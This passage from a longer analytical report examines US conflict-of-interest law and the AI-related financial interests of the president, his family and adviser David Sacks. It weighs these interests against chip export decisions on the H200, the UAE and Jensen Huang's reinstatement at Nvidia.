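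Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the controls can last. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalent chips, and export controls increase their incentive to do so. If freely available models that are slightly behind the best are good enough for most business and military purposes, many countries won't need a large stock of advanced chips. On this account, controls can delay the spread of advanced AI, but they can't provide the lasting control that early nuclear planners wanted over uranium. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on rules.

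The usual comparisons of laboratories miss how ownership affects control of materials and hardware. While the US government owned all the country's fissile material, it could keep the material at home without having to compensate or overrule a private supplier. When it refuses an export licence for chips, Nvidia and its shareholders lose a sale. But advanced chips have few suppliers, which makes those suppliers relatively easy to regulate. A government that wanted to track every chip could start with the records of a few companies, but it would have no obvious place to start tracking every copy of a downloaded model.

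## Financial disclosures: what US officials own in AI companies

The conflict-of-interest law that Congress rewrote in 1962, after the Dixon-Yates affair, still applies to nearly everyone in the executive branch. Under section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, officials commit a crime if they take a personal and substantial part, including by giving advice, in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interest can also belong to the official's spouse, minor child or business partner, or to a company with which the official is discussing a job. So a Commerce Department employee who owned a large block of Nvidia shares couldn't normally work on Nvidia's application for an export licence.

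The employee could sell the shares, leave the application to a colleague, or get an ethics waiver. For a waiver, whoever appointed the employee must decide in advance and in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the employee's work. That person presumably wants the employee to do the job. The test is even looser for temporary officials on advisory committees, because the appointing official only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

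The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* also lists blind trusts among the remedies. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's assets without telling the official what the trust holds (Maskell, 2005, *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials*). Officials know what they put in, so the trust becomes blind only as the trustee sells those assets and buys others.

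Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* records two in the 2026 fiscal year. The law probably has most of its effect when new officials sell shares to avoid breaking it.

### The president's exemption

Section 208 doesn't bind the president, because a neighbouring section, available on GovInfo, excludes the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges. The 1962 law didn't mention the president. The Justice Department raised constitutional questions about applying it to him, and Congress later wrote the exclusion into the definitions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* explains. A Commerce Department employee with a conflict can pass a licence decision to a colleague, but nobody else holds the president's powers, so a president who had to step aside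 might be unable to do the job.

That is an argument against making presidents step aside from decisions, but a much weaker one against making them sell their shares, which would leave their powers intact. No law requires them to sell either. *Presidential Conflicts of Interest, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes an official analysis that found "no current legal requirement" for a president to give up financial interests because of a conflict, and that called disclosure the principal method of control.

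Custom used to constrain presidents' investments more than it does now. According to *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026), the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, has long advised presidents to act as though section 208 applied to them. Jimmy Carter put his peanut farm into a blind trust. Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and both George Bushes also used blind trusts, and Barack Obama held assets such as index funds, which spread money across so many companies that no single one matters much.

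Donald Trump kept his businesses and put his assets in a revocable trust, which his eldest son manages. The owner of a revocable trust can see what it holds and take back control, as Eisen, Painter and Canter (2026) point out in *Time to Fill the Ethics Loopholes Exposed by Trump’s Nvidia Dealings*. All three have worked as government ethics lawyers, under presidents of both parties, and all three campaign on this subject. Canter is chief counsel of Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group that has published a long report on the Trump family's businesses.

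### What the filings can show

Disclosure therefore has to be the main safeguard against conflicts of interest. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires senior officials to report their trades in shares and bonds above $1,000, but it doesn't forbid the trades. According to Axios' *Trumpworld's presidential gold rush*, Trump is the first president whose trading has triggered the requirement.

Officials have to report only a range for the value of each trade. In *OGE Form 278-T* (2026), an Office of Government Ethics filing, the president reported selling between $100,001 and $250,000 of shares in Uber and between $1,000,001 and $5,000,000 in TransDigm, an aircraft-parts maker. The range widens when trades are added together. For June 2026 alone, *Trump’s stock disclosure shows more than 1,000 trades in June* (Lowenkron, 2026) reports a total of between $78.1 million and $263.1 million.

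Subtracting sales from purchases makes the result even less precise. If an official reports buying $1 million to $5 million of a company's shares and selling $500,000 to $1 million, the net purchase could be anywhere from zero (the smallest purchase minus the largest sale) to $4.5 million (the largest purchase minus the smallest sale).

Officials also disclose trades weeks after they happen, even when they follow the rules. Benzinga's *Trump's Trading Disclosure Shows Activity In Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Oracle* (2026) puts the reporting window at 30 to 45 days. The president reported the 17 April sales of Uber and TransDigm in late June, and his September trades became public only in mid-November.

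Longer gaps in disclosure can mislead people. When the president's trades for early 2026 came out, the news site NOTUS called them a departure from his first year back in office, when he had largely bought bonds. The government then published his annual report on 30 June, and one analysis of it estimated that he had made more than 14,000 share trades in that first year, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

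In his 927-page annual report, the president acknowledged paying late fees on trades he hadn't previously disclosed and leaving out licensing deals for watches, sneakers and fragrances, according to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026). His own appointees police these lapses. The fines for late filing are too small to give a rich person a reason to file on time. The Daily Beast reports two, in March and August, of $200 each.

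### The president's Nvidia shares

Journalists have used these filings to estimate how much Nvidia stock the president owns. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from the annual report, as reported in ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). The August 2026 estimate comes from a Washington Post review of later trades. Reuters summarised that review in The Straits Times' *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (2026), which also includes the 2024 figure. The last column shows what the president would lose if a new rule, such as a ban on some exports, cut the share price by 10%.

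| Date | Estimated Nvidia holding | Loss if the share price fell 10% |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million | $61,500 to $130,000 |
| End of 2025 | At least $12 million | At least $1.2 million |
| End of August 2026 | $13 million to $62 million | $1.3 million to $6.2 million |

The top of the August estimate is almost five times the bottom. The reporting bands would produce about that ratio, since the top of both the $1 million to $5 million band and the $5 million to $25 million band is five times the bottom.

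The president's Nvidia holding grew at least ninefold during 2025. Nvidia's share price rose by only about 40% that year, so most of the increase must have come from purchases. Some of the buying has an innocent explanation. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out a fraud penalty of nearly $500 million against the president, which freed money he had set aside, according to a New York Times report cited by JURIST. It is hard to say whether the stake grew again in 2026, because the minimum reported value rose by only $1 million and the maximum for 2025 is missing.

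These sums are small relative to Trump's wealth, which the Daily Beast puts at about $6.5 billion. Even a $62 million stake would be less than 1% of that, and a 10% fall in Nvidia's price would cost him at most a thousandth of what he owns. ABC News also describes the shares as a small part of his portfolio, and Nvidia is so big that most American investment portfolios contain some of its stock. The shares alone therefore look like a fairly weak motive for him to change national policy, though a stronger one than earlier presidents with blind trusts would have had.

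The White House says the president couldn't have acted on any such motive in these trades. Its spokesman, Davis Ingle, told ABC News that outside institutions run the accounts with computer models that copy recognised share indexes, such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what they buy or when. Trump told CBS that he has "no idea what the hell they're buying."

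Some of this is plausible, because anyone who copies a broad American index has to buy a lot of Nvidia stock. If Nvidia made up 7% of the index, a copy containing $62 million of Nvidia would be worth almost $900 million, which isn't absurd for someone this rich. An account that copies an index by holding its individual stocks may also trade constantly to keep matching it.

But the filings label some of the trades "unsolicited", including a purchase of up to $100,000 in Micron, which makes memory chips for AI. Brokers normally use that word when the client proposes a trade, and Warren and Garcia asked the president to explain it. The label could have another explanation, such as an outside manager instructing the broker on the client's behalf. However, an investor who only wanted the returns of an index could buy an index fund. Eric Trump's claim that the family's assets are in a blind trust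 is harder to defend, because his father has signed reports that list thousands of the trades.

Even if the White House is right about every trade, the president still has a conflict of interest. Richard Painter, George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, told Mollman that outside managers may ease worries about a president trading on secret government information. They don't remove the conflict, because he still gains when Nvidia does, whoever chose the shares. It would help if the president didn't know what he owned, but newspapers have reported that he owns Nvidia stock. Another White House spokesperson told Axios, "There are no conflicts of interest." That can be true only in the sense that the criminal conflict-of-interest statute doesn't cover the president.

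Nobody has shown that the president broke the law. Mollman notes that the September filing doesn't establish that he directed a trade, used inside information or benefited from a particular decision. A list of shares also can't show why he made a decision. The Brennan Center, which wants stricter rules, thinks little if any of the profiteering it criticizes is illegal.

Nvidia's shares fell after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, amid a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Trump pressed the directors to take Huang back. On November 23 the board reinstated him, and the shares closed more than 30% higher. Trump told CNBC, "I made the deal." Eisen and colleagues cite a report that Trump's stake in Nvidia gained as much as $15 million that day.

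The White House's explanation is that Huang's departure was dragging down the stock market and threatening the economy. The Nasdaq did rise more than 6.5% when he returned, so millions of other investors gained too. Eisen and colleagues object that the public can't tell whether he was acting for the country or for his portfolio.

### Data centres and the family's firms

The president's accounts hold other AI-related companies besides Nvidia. CREW's *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock* (2026) lists eleven firms that build, own or equip data centres, including CoreWeave and Equinix. At the end of 2025, Trump had between $2.9 million and $9.5 million in them, at least seven times as much as a year earlier. CREW, a watchdog group that often criticises Trump, left out Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, which run many of the largest data centres. Including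 them would add tens of millions of dollars to the total.

The president's accounts have also sold AI shares, including up to $26.55 million of Microsoft and up to $25 million of Meta in February 2026, according to Warren and Garcia's letter. Trading in and out of these companies looks less like a long-term bet on AI, but it gives the president a financial interest in many more government decisions.

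Donald Trump's sons have invested in AI more deliberately than he has. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, an investment firm whose assets have grown from $200 million to $3.5 billion in about a year, according to Axios. The firm has backed Anduril, which makes AI-guided weapons, and several other military suppliers listed in Democracy Defenders Fund's *The Family Legacy* (2026). It has also raised a $1.2 billion fund for data centres, according to the Korean-language 헤럴드경제 미주판's *AI 속도조절은 ‘안돼’라더니…트럼프 父子, 반도체·데이터센터에 거액 베팅* (2026). Both sons are officers of firms that have invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026).

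Some of these companies depend on the government for business. The Washington Post linked the sons' investments to 15 companies that together received about $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans, according to the Taiwanese report *川普政府加速AI布局 家族投資與政府合約引發利益衝突討論* (吳, 2026). In August 2026 several Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine the contracts. Nobody has found that the companies or the family broke the law. The total doesn't show favouritism by itself, because investors who expect the Pentagon to buy more drones will put money into drone makers, and some of those firms will then win contracts.

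Even if Section 208 covered the president, it would largely exclude his sons' investments, because it counts the interests of minor children but not adult ones. Yet a father may care more about his sons' wealth than about one of his own investments. The value of a stake in a small private company can also depend on a single contract, unlike the value of Nvidia shares. The family's interests, which include a cryptocurrency company with an Emirati investor, may therefore matter more than the more widely reported Nvidia holding.

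### David Sacks

David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had to obey section 208, unlike the president. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and joined the White House as a special government employee, a status for temporary experts who work no more than 130 days in any 365. These employees can keep outside jobs, and their ethics rules are looser because their service is supposed to be short. Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that Sacks would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. He stayed in the role until March 2026, so he could have complied only by working part-time.

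The White House gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, the cryptocurrency waiver covered general policy on the whole digital-asset industry and came a month after Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Government Ethics. In the waivers, the White House said that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

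Sacks sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to public documents NPR describes in *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025). Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called the waivers a "sham" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance. She thought they lacked the objective analysis that would show he was serving the public.

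Sacks replied on his podcast that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him "a lot of money". He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His spokeswoman told the Times he had followed the rules for special government employees.

He and Clark could both be right, because a man can lose money by selling hundreds of millions of dollars of shares and still have a large stake in what he kept. The number of companies doesn't show how large that stake is, since many start-ups fail and a venture firm's holdings belong partly to its clients. Clark's complaint about the process is stronger than any argument based on the number of companies. In the Dixon-Yates case, a superior's knowledge of the conflict was no defence. Section 208 now lets a superior approve a conflict, but here the approval came from the office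 of a president who has AI investments himself. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed requiring the White House to get the ethics office's agreement before issuing such waivers.

It is hard to know whether the investments changed Sacks's advice. In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order against state AI laws, an order that several AI companies had wanted for months. But someone who has spent a career funding start-ups may sincerely dislike regulation. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who campaigned against Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a bigger problem for him than the conflicts of interest.

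Sacks still advises the president as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a post he took in March 2026. The council writes reports and recommends policies. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. The title makes the group's opinion clear, but the council's membership is public record. A council like this can hardly be independent of the industry, but it can only advise, and a government that excluded everyone with AI investments would lose much of the expertise it needs.

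### Congress and other governments

Members of Congress, whom section 208 also exempts, trade in these companies too. In July 2022 the husband of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House, sold between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia shares days before the House voted on subsidies for chipmakers. Her spokesman said her husband had sold at a loss to end speculation about the shares and didn't discuss trades with her beforehand. Like the White House's defence of Trump, this may answer the charge of trading on inside knowledge, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, which Pelosi had for as long as her husband owned the shares.

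Warren and Garcia, who support banning members of Congress from trading shares, say that Trump's share trades in 2025 exceeded those of all 535 members combined. They put his trades at up to $1.06 billion and cite an estimate of over $635 million for Congress. Trump's figure is the top of a range, so the true gap may be smaller.

Some other democracies publish less. Britain's list of ministers' interests generally leaves out the value of their holdings. Canada offers a closer comparison with the American presidency. Before becoming prime minister in 2025, Mark Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management, part of a group that invests heavily in data centres. He put his assets in a blind trust and accepted a screen, under which his chief of staff and the country's top civil servant keep decisions about Brookfield away from him. This shows that a head of government can step aside from some decisions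 while the government continues to function. But Carney knew that he had put Brookfield share options into the trust, and both people who run the screen work for him.

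## Case studies: US decisions on the sale of AI chips

Donald Trump has no equivalent of the ethics screen that keeps decisions about Brookfield away from Mark Carney. While his accounts held Nvidia shares, he announced that the company could sell more powerful chips to China. His administration agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates after a member of its ruling family invested in the Trumps' cryptocurrency company. In November 2026, he helped Nvidia's chief executive get his job back.

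### The H200 and the government's share

In April 2025 the Trump administration effectively stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. It reversed this decision that summer and secured 15% of the revenue from sales of these older chips, a deal mentioned in Madhani and Rugaber's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026). On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, though a generation behind Nvidia's best. The government would take 25% of the revenue from these sales, according to JD Supra.

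The president's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock on 6 January 2026 and up to $100,000 of stock in AMD, whose MI325X chip the new policy also covered. A week later the Commerce Department issued the rule that put the policy into effect. Under the rule, officials would judge each licence application for these chips on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it.

The government collects its share through a tariff on imports. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test them first, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before they can go to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips not intended for American use, according to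 White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The National Law Review warned companies that H200s passing through the United States on their way to China could face this tariff. The government probably taxes the chips as imports because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

If a chip had a hypothetical declared value of $30,000, the government would receive $7,500 from its sale, and 100,000 such chips would bring in $750 million. The US government therefore has its own financial reason to approve sales, as the French state did when it sold reactors, and would still have it if the president sold all his shares.

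Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Critics from both parties think the policy strengthens China's armed forces. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had reportedly received approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, some of them to companies tied to its military (Associated Press, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*, 2026). Approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered, however, and David Sacks had said that China was rejecting the H200, according to a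 note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

Warren and Representative Robert Garcia also object to the date of the share purchase. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren, they cite it among trades that raise the question of whether the president uses government knowledge to invest. The purchase is a weak example because Trump had made the main news public on 8 December, 29 days before his accounts bought the Nvidia shares. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), refers back to that statement. An insider might still have known the date and exact terms of the rule in advance.

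The January purchase was also relatively small. The president's accounts already held at least $12 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, so the purchase added at most about a twelfth. If his investments influenced the H200 policy, they did so before 8 December, and nobody outside the White House knows whether he considered them then.

### How to weigh the timing of a trade

The president's accounts trade so often that some purchases are bound to come just before good news. Bloomberg counted more than 3,700 trades in the first three months of 2026, or about 60 for every day the market was open. (Warren and Garcia's letter uses a count of 3,555.)

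Suppose, using invented numbers, that the accounts buy 300 different stocks and each company has a 1% chance of receiving good news from the government in the following week. Even if whoever chose the stocks knew nothing about the news in advance, the expected number of purchases followed by good news is 300 × 0.01, or three. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so a critic who searched the list for a suspicious purchase would almost certainly find one.

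The expected number of matches also grows with the time allowed between the purchase and the news. If the critic counts any news within four weeks of a purchase, each stock has nearly a 4% chance of a match and the expected number rises to about 12. The gaps vary widely in the letter from Senator Warren's office. The accounts bought Microsoft stock a day before the company won an Air Force contract, but they made their first listed purchase of Boeing stock three months before Trump announced a sale of aircraft to China.

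The letter gives at least 15 examples, but five of them include purchases made on the same day, 10 February 2026, when the accounts bought shares in Nvidia, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Motorola Solutions and Axon. These purchases were probably part of one large reshuffle, so the five examples are not independent. The letter also leaves out purchases that were followed by bad news or no news. Without those, readers cannot tell whether the accounts did better than chance.

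Even some of the examples fit the accusation poorly. In February the accounts sold up to $5.3 million of shares in Palantir, a data company, and in March they bought up to $545,000 worth. Trump praised Palantir online in April, and its share price jumped. Someone who had planned that post to make money is unlikely to have sold so much first.

The February purchase of Nvidia shares, worth at least $1 million, came on the day Vice President JD Vance announced approval for the sale of another 41,000 advanced chips to a project in Armenia. Officials must have known about the approval in advance. But the whole project was to cost $4 billion, and Nvidia's annual sales exceed $200 billion, so the news could not have moved the share price much.

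Comparing the accounts with an index fund over the same weeks would give better evidence. If the accounts copy indexes, as the White House says, their purchases should look much like the fund's. The purchase of between $1 million and $5 million of Axon shares looks odd on this test, because Axon is tiny compared with Nvidia and a copy of a broad index would need very little of it. A second index that gives smaller companies more weight could innocently explain the purchase. Investigators could settle the matter by asking the managers which indexes they were copying and what instructions they received.

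Even proof that the dates were a coincidence would not remove the president's conflict of interest.

### The Emirati investment

The Emirati case involves one very large payment, so chance matches among thousands of trades can't explain it. In September 2024, Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, with Steve Witkoff and his sons. Witkoff later became Trump's Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Tahnoon, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, is the Emirates' national security adviser and chairs G42, an AI company that wanted American chips.

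Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff. The president's Nvidia shares were worth at most $58 million at the end of 2025, according to Madhani and Rugaber, so a 10% rise in the share price would have added at most $5.8 million, about a thirtieth of what his family's companies received from the Emiratis.

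| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Tahnoon's side agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX, another firm Tahnoon controls, will use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws a rule from Joe Biden's presidency that would have capped Emirati purchases of advanced chips |
| 14 May 2025 | The two governments announce a preliminary agreement for 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 |
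| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the World Liberty stake |

The digital currency in the May deal is a stablecoin, which is meant to stay worth one dollar. The company that issues it can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would receive about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate quoted by the Senate Banking Democrats. The deal therefore gave the family a financial interest in Emirati business that continued after the first payment.

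American officials had worried for years that chips sold to the Emirates would help China. Biden's officials feared that China might use Emirati data centres to develop weapons. Intelligence agencies reportedly found that G42 had supplied American technology that China used to improve its missiles. G42 promised to give up its Chinese investments, but reports suggest that it moved them to a new firm.

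The administration argued that if America didn't supply friendly countries, China would. The Emirates also promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those they built at home. After the Wall Street Journal's report, Trump said he hadn't known about the investment and that his sons and family handled the business. The White House said he took no part in business deals that could affect his official duties.

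If Trump didn't know who had paid, the payment couldn't have influenced him directly. But World Liberty put G42's chief executive and general counsel on its board, so people inside the company knew about the connection. It is unknown whether anyone mentioned it to Trump, what Tahnoon hoped to get for his money, or whether anyone discussed the investment and the chips together.

Some evidence points against a simple exchange of money for chips. By withdrawing Biden's rule, the Commerce Department freed many other countries from the same caps. G42 then waited six months for its first authorisation, which covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement. On the same day Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, got permission to buy the same number without having bought 49% of World Liberty. However, the comparison is imperfect because the Trumps also have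 property deals in Saudi Arabia.

The staff report lists ten decisions that helped the Emirates, from an arms sale to a faster system for approving foreign investments. Like the list of share trades, it omits decisions that went the other way. The report concludes only that the ten decisions "raise the possibility" of a scheme in which the Emirates paid for favours, and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

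But the secrecy was harmful even if nobody traded favours. Public disclosure is the main safeguard against a president's conflicts of interest, and the public did not learn who had bought almost half of World Liberty until more than a year after the sale. By then the administration had made its most important decisions about selling chips to the UAE. If members of Congress had known about the investment, they could have asked about it before those decisions.

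### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. News organisations had reported that he had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence, and they suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Reuters couldn't confirm her links to Chinese intelligence.

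On 16 November Trump said he "would not mind" if Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. The next day its chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board didn't intend to. Over the next few days Trump asked for it more and more openly. He joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for it, according to a Semafor report quoted in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. On 23 November, eleven days after Huang had left, the directors voted unanimously to take him back. Trump said that he had convinced them, according to Gioino's *'Totally involved'* (2026).

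The board had asked whether Huang's return would endanger national security. Nvidia said information from senior government officials had made it confident there was no risk. According to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026), Trump said the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Blanche has since said the same himself.

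The assurance had less evidence behind it than the board may have supposed. The Justice Department never formally investigated Huang, according to *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security threat* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne. Blanche relied on investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, in which Nvidia cooperated and was not a target. They found no sign that Huang was working for China or had knowingly passed it sensitive technology. This counts in his favour, but investigators looking into a customer's shipments may never ask what a supplier's chief executive told a friend.

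Accounts of the intelligence agencies' opinion differ. Gooding's *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’* reports that Blanche described a "collective consensus" among federal agencies that there was no security risk. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Trump acted despite his national security agencies' concerns. Both accounts could be true if the agencies were worried about Alice Huang but not Jensen Huang.

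The directors may have needed the assurance mainly as legal protection. Shareholders could have sued them for rehiring someone who later turned out to be a security risk. A corporate governance expert quoted in Rogelberg's *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (2026) thinks Huang's return became inevitable once the board was no longer legally vulnerable. Nvidia also needs the administration's licences to sell its best products in many countries, so its directors had reason to listen when the president called. The share price, which had fallen sharply without Huang, gave them another reason. It rose 31.5% on the day he returned, the biggest daily gain since 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

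Asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, Trump replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." He also worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of putting "his own financial interests" before national security, according to Kight, Solender and Santaliz's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (2026). The Republicans quoted in the article mostly asked what had changed the board's mind and how anyone could be sure there was no risk. Madhani and Rugaber add that Huang was a trusted adviser to the White House and a big donor to the president's new ballroom.

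The timing of one purchase makes insider trading look less likely. The New York Times reported that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Trump about the relationship in May 2026. Anyone who knew about it could have guessed that Nvidia's shares would fall when the story came out, yet the president's accounts bought up to $380,000 more of them only weeks before it did. This fits the White House's claim that he doesn't direct the trades, though it doesn't rule out other reasons for wanting the price to recover.

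The inquiries continue. House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had obeyed export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nvidia has delayed filing its quarterly results while it investigates whether the relationship led to any violation of American law (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*, 2026). On 6 December Blanche said he still had no evidence that Huang had committed a crime, but that prosecutors would charge anyone at Nvidia who had.

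Blanche was more cautious than Trump, who had already said that Huang was "exonerated". The prosecutors work for Trump, and any who found evidence against Huang would now have to contradict the president. Trump can't have known what they would find, so his statement made the government's inquiry less independent, whether or not he was thinking about his shares.

### Decisions that cost Nvidia sales

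The administration has also made decisions that hurt Nvidia. Export controls had restricted the shipment of chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. On 19 November 2026, while Trump was campaigning for Huang's return, a new rule on remote access to chips took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

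The rule seems to matter. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Data centres that can't serve Chinese customers will probably buy fewer chips, but demand is so strong that Nvidia may sell some of the chips they don't buy to other customers.

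The Commerce Department also restricted seven Asian companies that month, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026). The Justice Department's investigation of Megaspeed could deprive Nvidia of a customer and embarrass it further. These actions show that the government does not always put Nvidia's share price first.

The administration's tighter rules don't prove that it acts independently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has close ties to Nvidia, according to the Associated Press, though that doesn't establish why his department delayed. By then both parties in Congress were investigating chip smuggling, so the administration may have tightened some rules to avoid stricter ones. But officials normally spend months drafting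 a rule like the one on remote access, so they had probably begun work on it before the scandal over Huang.

AI chips are hard to track partly because of how they are sold. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell servers to data centres, who may rent them to somebody else. Huang told senators that he couldn't easily know the final users because "they're not my customers". Nvidia has developed software to verify where its chips are, but Huang said some customers and countries might refuse it. A state-owned chipmaker that sold through the same chain would also struggle to identify the final users, but it would have less commercial reason to let customers refuse the software.

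### Rival explanations

Belief in exporting American technology explains more of these decisions than any other public-spirited motive. Sacks and Huang have long argued that countries which buy American chips will depend on American companies instead of Chinese ones. That argument supports selling older chips to China and the newest to friendly governments, while keeping the newest away from Chinese companies, and so it explains the decisions on the H200, the Emirates and remote access. The White House gave a similar account after the Senate hearing, saying that the most advanced chips must not go to Chinese shell companies. People can disagree with the strategy without thinking that anyone was paid to adopt it.

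It doesn't explain why a president would spend days trying to get one executive rehired, but fear of a market crash does. Trump had staked economic growth on AI, and Madhani and Rugaber describe how market movements have shaped his decisions on tariffs and the war with Iran. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7% on the day Huang returned, and a president with no Nvidia shares could easily have wanted that. But fear of a crash has little to do with the Emirates, and it can hardly explain a rule that restricted Nvidia's sales during the same slump.

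Bargaining with China may have influenced the H200 decision. Trump announced it less than six weeks after he and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. According to JD Supra, the administration also found that some of China's trade practices justified retaliation, but it put off acting. Selling better chips would have been another way to preserve the truce. But if Sacks was right that Beijing was rejecting the H200, allowing its sale was a strange concession. Trump may have overestimated how much Xi wanted the chips.

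Private gain could explain the H200 decision, the Emirati agreement and Huang's return, but not the remote-access rule. It is more plausible in the Emirati case than in the other two, because the family received much more money and the public didn't know about it. In the Nvidia cases, the president's possible profit was small compared with his wealth, and he had obvious political reasons to act the same way.

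These motives can also work together. Someone who sincerely believes in exporting chips may examine the security objections less carefully, perhaps without noticing, if the exports make his family richer. A record of who proposed each decision, who objected and what the president knew about the money would help to separate the motives. Warren has asked the administration which senior officials gave Nvidia's board their "input". The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

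## Lobbying and election money set against the laws that passed

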